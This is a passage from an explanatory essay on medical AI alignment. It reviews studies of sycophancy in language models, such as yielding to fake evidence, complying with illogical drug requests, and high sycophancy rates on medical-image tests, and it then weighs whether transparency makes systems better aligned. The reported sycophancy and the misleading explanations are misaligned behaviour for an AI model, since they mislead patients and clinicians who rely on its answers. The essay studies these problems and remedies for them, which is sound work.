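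Fake evidence made models more likely to accept a false claim in the first question, but less likely to give in once they had answered. In the second case, the models paid more attention to the evidence in their written reasoning, although that reasoning may not reveal what changed the answer.

Developers can reduce sycophancy. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, found that models complied with up to 100% of illogical requests about equivalent drugs, even though they had the knowledge to spot the problem. Telling the models that they could refuse, reminding them to recall the facts and fine-tuning them on examples brought rejection rates close to perfect. In *EchoBench* (2025), a test of models that read medical images, most models had sycophancy rates above 60%, and showing them a few examples of how to respond reduced sycophancy the most. Google's MedGemma,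 a version of Gemma with extra medical training, changed its first choice in 48.3% of the close cases, compared with 79.2% for Gemma.

Asking clinicians to rate the answers is a less reliable remedy. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025) compared four ways of adapting a model to more than 8,000 treatment records. Clinicians consistently preferred a model with clearer reasoning to the most accurate one. They may have noticed something that the accuracy scores missed, such as whether a treatment was practical. But if developers train a model only to produce the answers doctors prefer, it may become better at persuading doctors than at choosing treatments.

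Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticize research on sycophancy in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* for not examining how people perceive it. The simulated patients can't show how often real patients would notice that a chatbot was only agreeing with them, or how many would see a doctor anyway.

### Does transparency make a system better aligned?

People link transparency to alignment for three reasons. Openness can help outsiders detect a wrong goal, let doctors and patients correct it, and force those who chose the goal to justify it. The proposed "Values In the Model" labels are mostly meant to help with detection. According to *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, they would report how a system behaves on a set of cases that involve value judgments. A label might show that a model usually agrees with most insurers but not with most patients. McDougall's value-flexible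 systems are meant to allow correction, as is information that lets a patient contest a diagnosis. Gabriel's search for principles that people could accept as fair depends on justification, because people can't endorse a threshold they don't know about.

An explained system can still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a hospital ranks patients for extra care with this invented formula:

predicted cost = $2,000 + $3,000 × chronic illnesses + $1,500 × specialist visits last year

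Every step of the formula is readable, but it can still rank a sicker patient lower. A patient with four illnesses and one visit scores $15,500, while a patient with three illnesses and four visits scores $17,000 and goes first. The formula helps a reader who asks whether visits measure need, but a doctor who sees only "high score, because of many visits" may well find that explanation convincing. Language models' explanations can mislead in a similar way. The models in Chandak's study usually discussed the values on both sides of a dilemma before recommending the same option as before, so an even-handed explanation is poor evidence that the recommendation is flexible.

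An opaque system can also serve patients well. Nobody can follow how Transpara, the software used in Sweden's MASAI trial, scores a mammogram, but the trial measured cancers diagnosed between screenings, an outcome that matters to women. Explaining each mark on a scan wouldn't show whether any of the extra cancers found with Transpara were harmless.

The most useful facts for checking a system's goals are mostly about the system as a whole: what it predicts, how the developers labelled the training data, where the threshold is and who chose it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the software's scores with how ill the patients were, which doesn't require understanding how the software calculated those scores.
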